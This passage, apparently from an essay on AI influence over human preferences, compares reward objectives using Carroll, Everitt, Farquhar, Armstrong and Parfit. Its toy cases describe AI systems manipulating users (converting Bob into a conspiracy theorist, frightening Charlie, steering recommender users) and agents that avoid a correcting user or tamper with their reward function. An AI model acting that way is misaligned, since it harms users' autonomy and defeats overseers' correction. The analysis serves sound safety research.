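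These figures measure behaviour and, in places, beliefs. The transcripts contain only what people typed, so we can't tell from them how the same people would have rated the assistant's conduct a month earlier, or what they would think now if they had talked to a friend instead. Vulnerability was associated with higher rates of disempowerment, but this doesn't establish cause, because people in distress may bring distorted beliefs to the conversation as well as acquire them there.

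Controlled experiments on persuasion come closer to showing that AI systems cause people to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

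Earlier work also suggests that AI persuades people through the information it gives them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others in which the factual richness of a model's responses mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model. Experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland likewise found that AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The results on personalisation conflict. The Hackenburg study found only small effects, whereas a 2024 study by Matz and others found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

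If the persuasion in these experiments comes mostly from information, they are mainly evidence about beliefs. Someone who hears new facts about a tax may change her mind about it while caring about the same things as before. Carroll and colleagues think that such a change should generally not count as a change in a person's reward function, although current reward-learning methods cannot tell the two kinds of change apart. But Bob's conversion is also a change of belief, and it reverses his view of how the AI should treat him. To find out whether persuasion has such effects on real people, researchers would have to ask them how they want an assistant to behave towards them, including in circumstances where they might come to feel differently. They would have to ask before and after people used the system, and ask the same questions of a group who never used it.

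## Initial preferences as the fixed standard

Suppose researchers did ask people, before they first used an assistant, how they wanted it to treat them. A developer could then hold the assistant to those answers for as long as it runs. Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0 to H − 1.

Here θ₀ is the person's evaluative state when the interaction begins. Nothing the AI does afterwards can alter it, so the objective no longer depends on preferences the AI can change. If Bob starts out natural, showing him conspiracies at every step scores −100H and leaving him alone scores 10H. The AI should therefore leave him alone, however pleased the converted Bob would have been. The formula also removes the need to compare ratings between a person's different selves. Multiplying the conspiracy theorist's ratings by a thousand changes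 nothing, because the sum doesn't include them.

Developers come close to optimising initial reward when they first learn a model of what someone wants, then train a system to maximise reward under that model over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues also count inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals by watching them act, as long as giving the demonstrations doesn't change those goals.

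### Scoring plans by the current reward function

Computer scientists reached a similar idea while addressing a different problem. If a system's reward function is a program on a nearby computer, a capable system could raise its score by editing the program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace one remedy to work by Schmidhuber in 2007. At each step k, the system scores its simulated futures by the reward function it has at that step. In their notation, Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) replaces Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θ is the reward function and the sum runs over the steps after k. They call this current-RF optimisation. Planning to edit the function later no longer raises a plan's score, because the current function determines that score.

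At the next step, however, the system uses whatever function it has by then, so its later choices may undo its earlier ones. A designer can have the system account for this when it plans, or have it plan as if it will always follow its current function. Everitt and colleagues compare the two designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Other squares let the agent change the function on its own.

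- An ordinary agent makes the function reward both objects, then collects both.
- An agent that anticipates changes to its function avoids the user and the other squares, and gathers rocks.
- An agent that ignores future changes neither avoids the user nor tampers, and ends up gathering diamonds.

The third design works as the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to influence its reward function if the function does not itself affect the state of the world and rates only states of the world, not which reward function is in force.

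A computer program can meet both conditions, but when the reward function is a person's evaluative state, the first condition usually fails. People's preferences affect what they do, and what they do changes the world. An AI can therefore have a reason to change someone's preferences to get that person to act, even if it ignores how the change would affect its own later objectives.

### Holding someone in place, or pushing them away

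In the *Overcooked* kitchen, the robot had a reason to block the player's way to the plates under real-time reward, but under initial reward it has a reason to keep her from handling onions. Carroll and colleagues represent her tastes by a number θ between 0 and 1. She gets θ points for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ points for each plate, and a finished soup adds 25 points. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

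She starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates and the score. She wanders into a far corner of the kitchen and finds only onions. Bringing one back would take almost no time and would help the team, but it would also move θ to ½. Since each soup needs three onions and one plate, her ratings of a soup would then change as follows.

| Her tastes | She delivers the plate | She delivers the onions |
|---|---|---|
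| At the start (θ = 0) | 26 | 25 |
| After one onion (θ = ½) | 25.5 | 26.5 |

After handling one onion, she would prefer working with onions, and each soup she made that way would be worth one point less by her initial preferences. Suppose she would never go back to plates, and the pair would make the same number of soups either way. The onion is worth about 8 points, since it is a third of a soup, so the robot does better by blocking her whenever nine or more soups remain. If the change helped the pair make more soups, letting her use the onion could be better, because one extra soup makes up for 25 lost plates.

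Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term for the danger that advanced AI might freeze the values of a whole society. Lock-in isn't always bad. A recovering alcoholic may want an assistant that helps keep her attitude to drink as it is. But the cook never asked the robot to preserve her preferences. She starts out indifferent to onions, and the robot keeps her from finding out that she would like them.

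Initial reward can also drive a person away from θ₀. Derek's assistant follows his early ambition, so it pushes him to write and keeps pushing after he comes to hate the writing life. Even if he then rated each step at −10 million, the same policy would still be optimal. The assistant could be defended on the grounds that Derek knew his ambition might not make him happy, as many people do when they take up a demanding vocation. But those people can quit, and under initial reward nothing Derek says later gives the assistant a reason to let him quit.

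A less plausible example shows the mechanism more clearly. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he drinks two. By his initial standard, this is an improvement from −1 to 0. By his new standard, it rates −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. The assistant has satisfied his old preference by replacing it with one by which he is worse off. This works because Charlie's preference affects how much he drinks, an effect that the first of Everitt and colleagues' conditions rules out.

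### Which day counts as the start?

Initial reward uses the user's preferences at the start of the interaction as its standard, but the timing of that start is often arbitrary. Diana's AI trainer would never nudge her to exercise if she installed it while tired, but would always nudge her if she installed it while energised, even on days when she was tired and objected. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then keep encouraging those patterns, although he would otherwise have come to question them.

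An earlier AI may also have shaped the person's initial state. Suppose an assistant trained on real-time reward has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the company then replaces it with one that follows initial reward. The second assistant takes its θ₀ from Bob as he is now, so it keeps showing him conspiracies. If chance returned him to his natural state, it would convert him again over his objections. Fixing the standard at θ₀ prevents each assistant from changing its own standard, but people use a succession of assistants, and an earlier one can still shape the standard that a later one follows.

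Choosing an earlier date would help Bob, because we know what he thought before the AI influenced him. It would help less for someone who has used assistants since childhood. She has no adult preferences from before she started using them, and what she wanted at six is a poor guide to how an assistant should handle her mortgage.

### Re-reading the preferences

A natural repair is to keep the standard up to date. At each step t, the AI reads the person's current state and takes the first action of the plan that maximises

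Σ R(θₜ; s_τ, a_τ, s_τ₊₁), summed over τ = t to t + H − 1.

The AI then discards the rest of the plan and reads the person's preferences again. Carroll and colleagues note that this is essentially the version of current-RF optimisation that ignores future changes.

Derek benefits somewhat from this, because once he is averse to poetry, the assistant detects the aversion and stops pushing him. If his old ambition then returns, the assistant will start again. Charlie does worse. When the assistant checks his preferences again, it finds that he wants three units of water and drinks two, and the best policy by that standard is to frighten him into aiming for four.

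Bob is also worse off if the AI re-reads his preferences at each step. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that something other than the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. An AI that still follows natural Bob's initial preferences does nothing, and he recovers at the next step, so he spends about 1% of his time as a conspiracy theorist. An AI that re-reads his preferences follows the new ones and keeps showing him conspiracies, so he never recovers unless another accident changes him back. There is a 63% chance that he is converted within 100 steps. Retraining a reward model every few months carries the same risk, because a person whose preferences have become locked in may ask to stay that way.

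After the first step, θₜ can depend on what the AI has already done, so it is no longer a fixed standard. An AI that ignores future re-readings of θₜ doesn't set out to control them, but its actions can still change θₜ as a side effect, and it then follows the changed version. An AI that anticipates the re-readings has a reason to keep the person from changing, as the agent in the grid world avoided the user who would have corrected it. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. With human preferences, the same conversation can be seen as an accident or an update, and someone has to decide which it was.

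The most drastic version shortens the horizon to a single step, so the AI chooses each action only for its immediate rating. Carroll and colleagues call this myopic reward. Influence that lowers the rating now to raise it later is no longer worthwhile, so the AI has no reason to influence natural Bob. But some influence raises the rating immediately. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a better immediate response than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less satisfied from then on. A one-step system shows the misleading headline. With their numbers, a system that plans at least two steps ahead each time would stick to ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

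How short-sighted a one-step objective is also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one reply from a chatbot, ordinary RLHF is close to myopic reward, and the chatbot can still flatter the user within that reply.

Retraining can remove the short-sightedness altogether. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time but scored each by the predicted length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains the predictor on the resulting data, the system converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found, as long as the predictions are accurate enough.

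This can happen with Bob's numbers when a recommender chooses one action at a time by the predicted total of his real-time ratings over a three-step session. At first the recommender does nothing, except for occasional experiments that supply data on the alternative.

1. The first predictor learns what follows when the system goes back to doing nothing after an experiment. For natural Bob at the start of a session, it predicts 30 for doing nothing and −190 for showing conspiracies, because the new theorist then hates being left alone. For a Bob who is already a theorist, it predicts that showing more conspiracies is better.
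2. The company deploys a system that acts on these predictions. It leaves natural Bob alone, but when an experiment converts him, it keeps showing him conspiracies.
3. The next predictor learns from this new behaviour. An experiment at the start of a session now leads to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats 30, so the next system converts Bob on purpose.

None of these systems planned beyond its next choice. Carroll and colleagues caution that real recommenders are messier, because accurate long-term predictions are hard to make, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder the results. It is not yet known how much these complications weaken the effect.

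### When may an earlier self bind a later one?

Both repairs assume that a person's new preferences should replace the old ones, but sometimes people want their old preferences to prevail. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

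Suppose someone asks you never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. You can refuse them later without any theory of successive selves, because addiction impairs their judgement. But Parfit supposes that the Russian's judgement is unimpaired, and most people think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. His wife can consistently refuse him only if she thinks that the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit argues that what matters in personal identity is psychological connection (of memory, character and intention), which comes in degrees. He says that this view makes her attitude more plausible but does not entail it.

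Alice's request that her assistant refuse her unhealthy food could be a case of either kind. If she asks for fast food because of a craving, the assistant may refuse, as a friend would refuse the cigarettes. If she has thought it over and decided that the diet was making her miserable, the ordinary view is that she can release the assistant from her earlier request. To follow θ₀ even then, the assistant would have to treat the present Alice as a different person, but people rarely change that much when they give up a diet.

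The Russian's case supports initial reward less than it seems to. He foresaw a particular change and asked for protection against it, whereas most people's initial preferences include no such request. Parfit notes that one can also ask for the promise "I shall help you, and all your later selves", which no change of character would undermine. A user might well prefer that promise from an assistant. The wife also commits only to withholding her signature, whereas initial reward could also lead her to hide newspapers that might weaken her husband's ideals, or to work on him in middle age until he was a socialist again.

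The view that explains her loyalty also limits what the young man can demand of the older one. Parfit finds it plausible that if the two are only weakly connected, the young man's promises don't bind the older man, since people can bind only themselves. *Later selves* calls the older man a "later self", but in the version from *Reasons and Persons*, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), the young man speaks of his "corrupted later self". "Corrupted" is the young man's judgment, and the older man might say that he had grown up. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends a right to "an open present", which is a later self's claim to pursue her own principles of action. The robot that keeps the cook away from onions violates something like this right.

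But the wife did not cause her husband's change of heart. If she had spent years talking him out of socialism so that he would release her, his release would be worth much less. An AI therefore has a better reason to stay loyal to θ₀ when it changed the person's preferences itself than when they changed for other reasons, but initial reward uses θ₀ as the standard in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward with another of Parfit's ideas, the present-aim theory, on which it is rational for people to act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit uses it against the view that rationality requires each of us to do what is best for our own life as a whole. He argues that the latter view is unstable because it attaches supreme importance to differences between people and none to differences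 between one person's present and future. But under the present-aim theory, I should act at forty on the aims I have at forty, so the theory supports re-reading better than it supports a frozen θ₀, as Carroll and colleagues partly concede. It is also a theory of what a person has reason to do. Even if it is rational for me to act on my present aims, that doesn't entitle an assistant to enforce them on me in ten years' time.

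### Can initial preferences leave room for growth?

A defender of initial reward can reply that θ₀ needn't be so narrow. People have meta-preferences, meaning preferences about how their own preferences should change, and many want to keep learning and to change their minds for good reasons. If θ₀ includes such wishes, an AI that follows it will let people change in these ways. The standard stays fixed, because the AI cannot alter the meta-preferences the person started with.

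The formula has to change to allow for this. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions score what happens in the world, so they can account for changes of preference only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the functions score the changes themselves. Suppose the cook values discovering a new interest, and twenty soups remain. Blocking her prevents a loss of about 20 points but causes a loss of 8, so the robot should step aside if she values the discovery at more than about 12. But if the robot gets those points every time her tastes change, it has a reason to keep changing them, by steering her back and forth between onions and plates. She would have to say which kinds of change she welcomes, and perhaps rule some out, as formal limits on influence try to do.

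Some people's meta-preferences would also prevent growth. The converted Bob wants to see conspiracies even if he stops believing them, and a user who endorses his unhealthy thought patterns may not want a chatbot to question them. For such people, adding meta-preferences to θ₀ makes lock-in worse. It also doesn't settle which starting date to use.

Even if someone welcomes changes to her preferences, that doesn't settle whether her initial preferences (θ₀) or her new ones should be the standard after she changes. If the new ones replace θ₀, including her new views about which further changes to welcome, a series of changes, each approved by the self before it, could lead somewhere that her first self would have rejected. The young Russian, for example, might have agreed to be moved by good arguments and gradually been persuaded into cynicism by middle age. If the AI helped choose the arguments,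 it has again influenced the standard. If θ₀ remains the standard instead, a woman of fifty has an assistant that allows her to change only in ways she approved of at twenty.

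## The preferences people would have had without the AI

Even without an assistant, the woman of fifty would have changed her mind about many things since she was twenty. A standard that followed those changes, but not any the assistant caused, would let her grow up without the assistant deciding how. To build such a standard, a designer needs a comparison policy under which the AI does nothing at every step, which Carroll and colleagues call the inaction policy, π_noop. A person's natural evolution is the course their evaluative states would take under this policy, and an AI influences the person if it changes that course.

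### Two objectives built on inaction

Carroll and colleagues define two objectives that use this comparison. Natural shifts reward scores each action by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing:

U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and θ runs over all evaluative states.

If inaction could lead to several evaluative states, the formula weights each state's rating by its probability.

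Constrained real-time reward goes back to the ratings people actually give at each step, but the AI may choose only policies that leave the natural evolution exactly as it was:

maximise the expected value of U_RT(ξ), subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

Natural shifts reward allows the AI to change a person but doesn't count the changed person's ratings, whereas the constraint forbids the AI from changing the person at all.

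If the AI leaves natural Bob alone, he stays natural, so natural shifts reward uses natural Bob's ratings throughout and protects him just as initial reward did. The constraint also protects him, because showing him conspiracies would convert him.

Natural shifts reward does better than initial reward if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives. An AI maximizing initial reward would keep him a theorist permanently. Without the AI, he would recover at the next step, so natural shifts reward uses his ratings as a theorist only at the first step. The AI shows him conspiracies at that step, earning 100 points, and then leaves him alone, earning 10 points a step. Under natural shifts reward, the *Overcooked* robot also has no reason to keep the cook away from onions, since she would have picked one up and come to enjoy the work if the robot had done nothing.

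The two objectives lead the assistant to treat Derek differently. Left alone, he keeps his ambition, so under natural shifts reward the assistant keeps pushing him to write, as it did under initial reward. It acts on the preferences he would have had if he had never taken up poetry, even though he has taken it up and is suffering. The constraint prevents the assistant from pushing him, because writing would change his preferences, and he is left wishing that it had.

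These are the best policies that Carroll and colleagues report for their examples.

| Example | Natural shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting out natural | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Derek | Keep pushing him to write | Do nothing |
| Clickbait reader | Keep showing clickbait | Show ordinary news |
| Diana, starting out tired | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Charlie | Frighten him into aiming for three units of water | Do nothing |

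Showing ordinary news counts as inaction in the clickbait case, so the constraint leads to inaction in all five cases. It would still let an AI do useful things that don't affect people's evaluations, such as booking a train. But an assistant that talks to people could hardly avoid shifting some probability, and a tutor or therapist could not work under the constraint. A designer could relax it to permit a limited amount of influence, but would then have to decide how much.

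Natural shifts reward also brings back the problem of comparing different selves. Suppose again that at each step, something other than the AI has a 1% chance of making Bob a theorist. After the first step, the formula gives natural Bob's ratings a weight of 0.99 and the theorist's a weight of 0.01. Showing conspiracies then scores −98 a step and doing nothing scores 8.9. If we multiply the theorist's ratings by a thousand, showing conspiracies scores 901 and doing nothing about −990, although the change doesn't affect how either self ranks the policies. Under initial reward, that rescaling made no difference. What a person would become without the AI is always uncertain, so a designer who uses this formula has to put the possible selves' ratings on a common scale.

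### Removing the reason to change someone

Charlie's assistant frightens him because his target affects how much he drinks, and a Charlie who had never been frightened would also rate the extra drinking highly. Counterfactual ratings can't prevent the assistant from frightening him, because it still gains from changing what the real Charlie does. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) also applies the counterfactual to the AI's predictions about the world.

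They divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what one wants from it and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. The designers of a recommender system may know how they want to price bandwidth, but they can't write down which political beliefs its users ought to hold.

Farquhar and colleagues then draw a causal diagram, with arrows from the AI's action to whatever it affects and on to the reward. The AI can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the action through that variable to the reward. Leaving preferences out of the reward function doesn't break the chain, because they still affect what people do. Their path-specific objective breaks it in the AI's calculations instead. At each decision:

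1. The designer specifies a default action and a policy for the steps that follow.
2. The AI, or a separate model, predicts how Z would develop after the default action.
3. The AI simulates what each available action would do to the rest of the world, with Z held to that prediction.
4. It takes the action with the highest simulated reward.

The score of action a is U(π, Z_ā, a). This is the total reward if the AI takes a and then follows π, while Z is set to the values Z_ā that it would have had after the default action ā.

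If Charlie's target is the delicate state, the simulation holds it at two units whatever the assistant does. Frightening him produces no extra drinking in the simulation, so the assistant has no reason to do it. Derek gets less protection, because a push that acts directly on what he does also gets him writing in the simulation, where he never loses his ambition.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent that always simulates the person as standing on the path calculates no benefit from pushing them, so it goes the long way. But if the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility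 is often what we want.

It is less welcome in Bob's case, because the prediction in step 2 starts from the current Z, not from Z as it was when the AI was first switched on. If an accident turns Bob into a theorist, the AI therefore keeps him one, even though it never has an incentive to do so. An AI that re-reads his preferences at each step would also keep him a theorist. Natural shifts reward avoids this because it uses a prediction of Bob's whole course from the first day.

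Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing an AI's incentive to change Z makes the AI safe only if Z is also stable, so that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but would survive being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and are pulled in many directions by different influences. This reasoning is less reassuring when someone consults a single assistant on everything.

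Their own recommender experiment, in which Z isn't stable, uses a simulation from earlier work by David Krueger and others. A recommender picks one of ten types of article to show each user. The simulation has ten types of user and assumes that they grow more interested in whatever they see. Training periodically copies the most successful recommenders. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences. It didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster, because giving people what they want means repeatedly showing them the same topics.

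### Charging the AI for the change

A designer worried about such side effects can measure how much people's preferences change and subtract that amount from the AI's score, whether or not the AI had an incentive to cause the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this before a company deploys a new recommender.

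In Carroll and colleagues' model, a user's preferences at time t form a vector uₜ, and an item of content with vector x gives the user value uₜ·x. The user picks one item from a list and is more likely to pick items they value more. Researchers can observe the lists and the choices but not the preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to take a user's history and produce a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. During training, they used the assumed choice rule to predict choices from these preferences, and adjusted the network until the predictions fit the recorded choices well.

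The model can forecast the effects of a recommender that nobody has used yet. The network predicts the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a list, and the model simulates a choice from it. The model then adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. Averaging over many runs estimates how people's preferences would change under the new recommender.

Next they needed a standard for judging the forecast. They picked two courses of preference that they considered fairly safe. In one, the user's initial preferences never change. In the other, preferences develop as they would if the recommender showed random content, which approximates having no recommender at all. The distance from a safe course is

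D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)],

where xₜ is the item the user actually chose. A recommender gets a large D if people enjoy its content only because of what it has done to their preferences. The training objective added up three valuations of the chosen items, with equal weight on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and their preferences under random content.

They tested the method on simulated users, since nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

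| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users into one small region of possible preferences, where their choices were more predictable. Its content would have had no value to these users under their original preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have developed with random content. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both of these safe baselines.

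Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, and few companies would consider that slight. The penalised system's higher sum is partly a result of how it was trained, which was to maximise that sum. The more informative result is that one recommender could do fairly well by all three sets of preferences at once. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they note that not every real setting will be like that.

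### Making the standard something the AI can only discover

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines precisely what it means for a standard to be outside an AI's control. The paper considers an agent that learns its goal while it is already acting. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns 10 points on the banker's reward function, and being a doctor earns 1 point on the doctor's, so the child scores higher if the parent recommends banking.

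A learning process gives the probability of each reward function R after any complete history h. It is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ), one set for each possible environment μ, such that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

In other words, the environment already determines what the agent should aim for, and the agent's actions only give it evidence about which environment it is in. A process meets the weaker condition of being unriggable if the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the reward function it will learn on average.

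The child's case can go three ways, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the parents certainly agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career.
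- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child picks a career by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse (Theorem 4). Any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, perhaps over a larger set of possible environments, that leads to the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour.

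They prove (Theorem 7) that a process is riggable if and only if, under some affine relabelling of the reward functions, the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 point available from the father's answer. It does this to choose which reward function it learns, but it scores lower by both than if it had asked the father, with 9 instead of 10 by the banker's reward function and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

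An AI that will adopt whatever preferences Bob reports next week is in the position of the child who knows what each parent will say. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward function by what the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default policy π:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h).

They explain it with an envelope containing a reward function. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own and put that inside. If we tell it to maximise the one that would have been there had we never turned the agent on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but the agent learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been inside.

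They compared the two designs in a small grid world. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew this. The ordinary learner avoided asking and went straight for the money, because staying uncertain left half the weight on the banker's reward function. It earned 4.9 points by its own estimate but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. The counterfactual learner went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. An assistant that updates on its user's answers could likewise have a reason to avoid questions whose answers would make its job harder.

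The remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable, whichever default policy is chosen. In the grid world, the mother's answer was correct because the default policy was to walk over to her. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct, and the agent would have been equally unable to influence it. The mathematics guarantees that the AI cannot change the standard once someone has picked the default, but the moral justification for that standard has to come from the choice of default.

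Armstrong and colleagues also point out that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable standard must therefore decide a great deal in advance, which leaves users less able to correct the system later.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Inaction is easy to describe for someone who has never used an assistant, but it is ambiguous for someone who has used one every day for years. It could mean that the assistant stops responding today, that it never existed, or that it carries on as last year's version did, and the person's preferences could be very different in each case. Suppose a man relies on his assistant to manage his anxiety. If it stopped responding, he might become distressed and change his view of many things. With that as the baseline, the constraint would require the assistant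 to leave him just as distressed.

Many systems cannot do nothing. A news feed, for example, always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect that a feed ranked by upvotes would show it by default, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the company's existing feed were full of clickbait, someone could argue that clickbait is the default. The constraint would then require the new system to disillusion its readers just as the old feed would have. Carroll and colleagues respond that the comparison is still useful for theory, and that designers should be especially careful about influence wherever they can't say what inaction would be. The advice is sensible, but the standard still gives the least help with the most widely used systems, because inaction is hard to define for them.

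Other AI systems make the problem worse. Suppose Bob uses two assistants, A and B, from different companies, and either can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If B shows him conspiracies at every step, he will be a theorist from the second step onward whatever A does. Natural shifts reward then scores A by the theorist's ratings, which are 100 for showing him conspiracies and −100 for not showing them. The constraint permits A to show them, because doing so makes no difference to Bob's preferences, and his real-time ratings favour it. The same reasoning applies to B. But if neither shows him conspiracies, each does best by leaving him alone. Neither assistant can alter its own standard, yet the pair can sustain either outcome, just as two opposite policies towards Bob were each best by their own standard when there was only one AI.

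Comparing both assistants with a world that contains neither would break the tie in Bob's favour. A regulator might reasonably require this baseline, since each company could otherwise excuse its conduct by pointing to the other companies. But it requires guessing how someone would have turned out in a society without AI, and the evidence for that guess shrinks as fewer people live anything like that life.

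### Who works out the counterfactual?

Nobody can observe what a user would have wanted without the AI. A company could keep a randomly chosen group of people off its system and follow their preferences over time. That would estimate how preferences change naturally on average, which may be enough to apply natural shifts reward to large groups. It would not show what any particular user would have wanted, and the system could still influence people in the group through friends who use it.

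Experiments are even less useful for the path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues note that no experiment can identify the effects this objective relies on beyond a single step. The experiment would have to show how the world responds when the AI takes an action while the person's preferences develop as if the AI had not taken it. A simulation can produce this combination, given further assumptions, but the results then depend on how accurate the simulation is.

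The recommender study suggests how such a model can fail. Carroll and colleagues used their learned model of users to train a long-horizon recommender without a penalty, then scored it with both that model and the true simulated preferences. When judged by the preferences users would have had under random content, the recommender scored 1.48 with the model, but its true score was −1.83. Its total over all three valuations was 7.17 with the model, compared with a true total of 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the two totals were close, at 15.15 and 15.52. The model still ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, so the company could have used the ranking to identify the right systems to worry about. But the model's largest errors were overestimates of the manipulative recommenders' scores, and a company that relied on a pass mark instead of a ranking might have approved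 one.

Such errors are more worrying if the AI builds the model itself. An assistant scored by what Bob would have wanted without it benefits from predicting that he would have become a theorist anyway. It can influence that prediction even though it can't change what he would in fact have wanted. Someone else could build the model and freeze it before the assistant goes into use. But a frozen model goes out of date, and updating it with data from current users brings in the effects the assistant has already had on them.

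### When unaided change goes badly

Suppose that, without the AI, Bob's friends would convert him permanently within a week. After that week, natural shifts reward uses the theorist's ratings, so the AI should show him conspiracies. The constraint forbids the AI to talk him out of his new beliefs, even if natural Bob asked on the first day for help in resisting his friends. Initial reward would have protected him, but natural shifts reward does not, because it accepts whatever changes would have happened without the AI. Those changes can include a gambling habit that grows into an addiction, contempt for foreigners picked up from colleagues, and the effects of manipulation by advertisers, cults and bad companions.

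One defence of using the preferences people would have had without the AI is that an AI is not responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. This gives the AI some reason to stay out of people's lives, though a weaker one when they ask for its help. It does not justify scoring the AI by preferences that would have been damaged even without it. A man who would have become a gambling addict anyway may have no complaint against an assistant that failed to prevent his addiction, but he could still complain if it helped him place his bets.

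Carroll and colleagues start from a more demanding idea of natural preference change, which is how preferences would develop if the user were omniscient and had full control over the process. There would be much better reason to respect such changes, but nobody can observe them, so Carroll and colleagues use random content instead. This stops the recommender from choosing what people see, but it doesn't make them better informed. A random feed also influences people, as the random policy did in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

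The defenders' better answer is that the baseline is a safeguard, not an ideal. Carroll and colleagues say in the recommender study that they don't know which preference shifts are good, only that things "shouldn't go too bad" if people stay near shifts we have some reason to trust. They list such shifts without claiming the list is complete, and they treat a large departure from them as a reason to investigate. They accept that this will penalise some harmless systems. They also combine two baselines with current preferences because they don't fully trust any of the three, and they say they wouldn't want a system that tried to keep people as they are.

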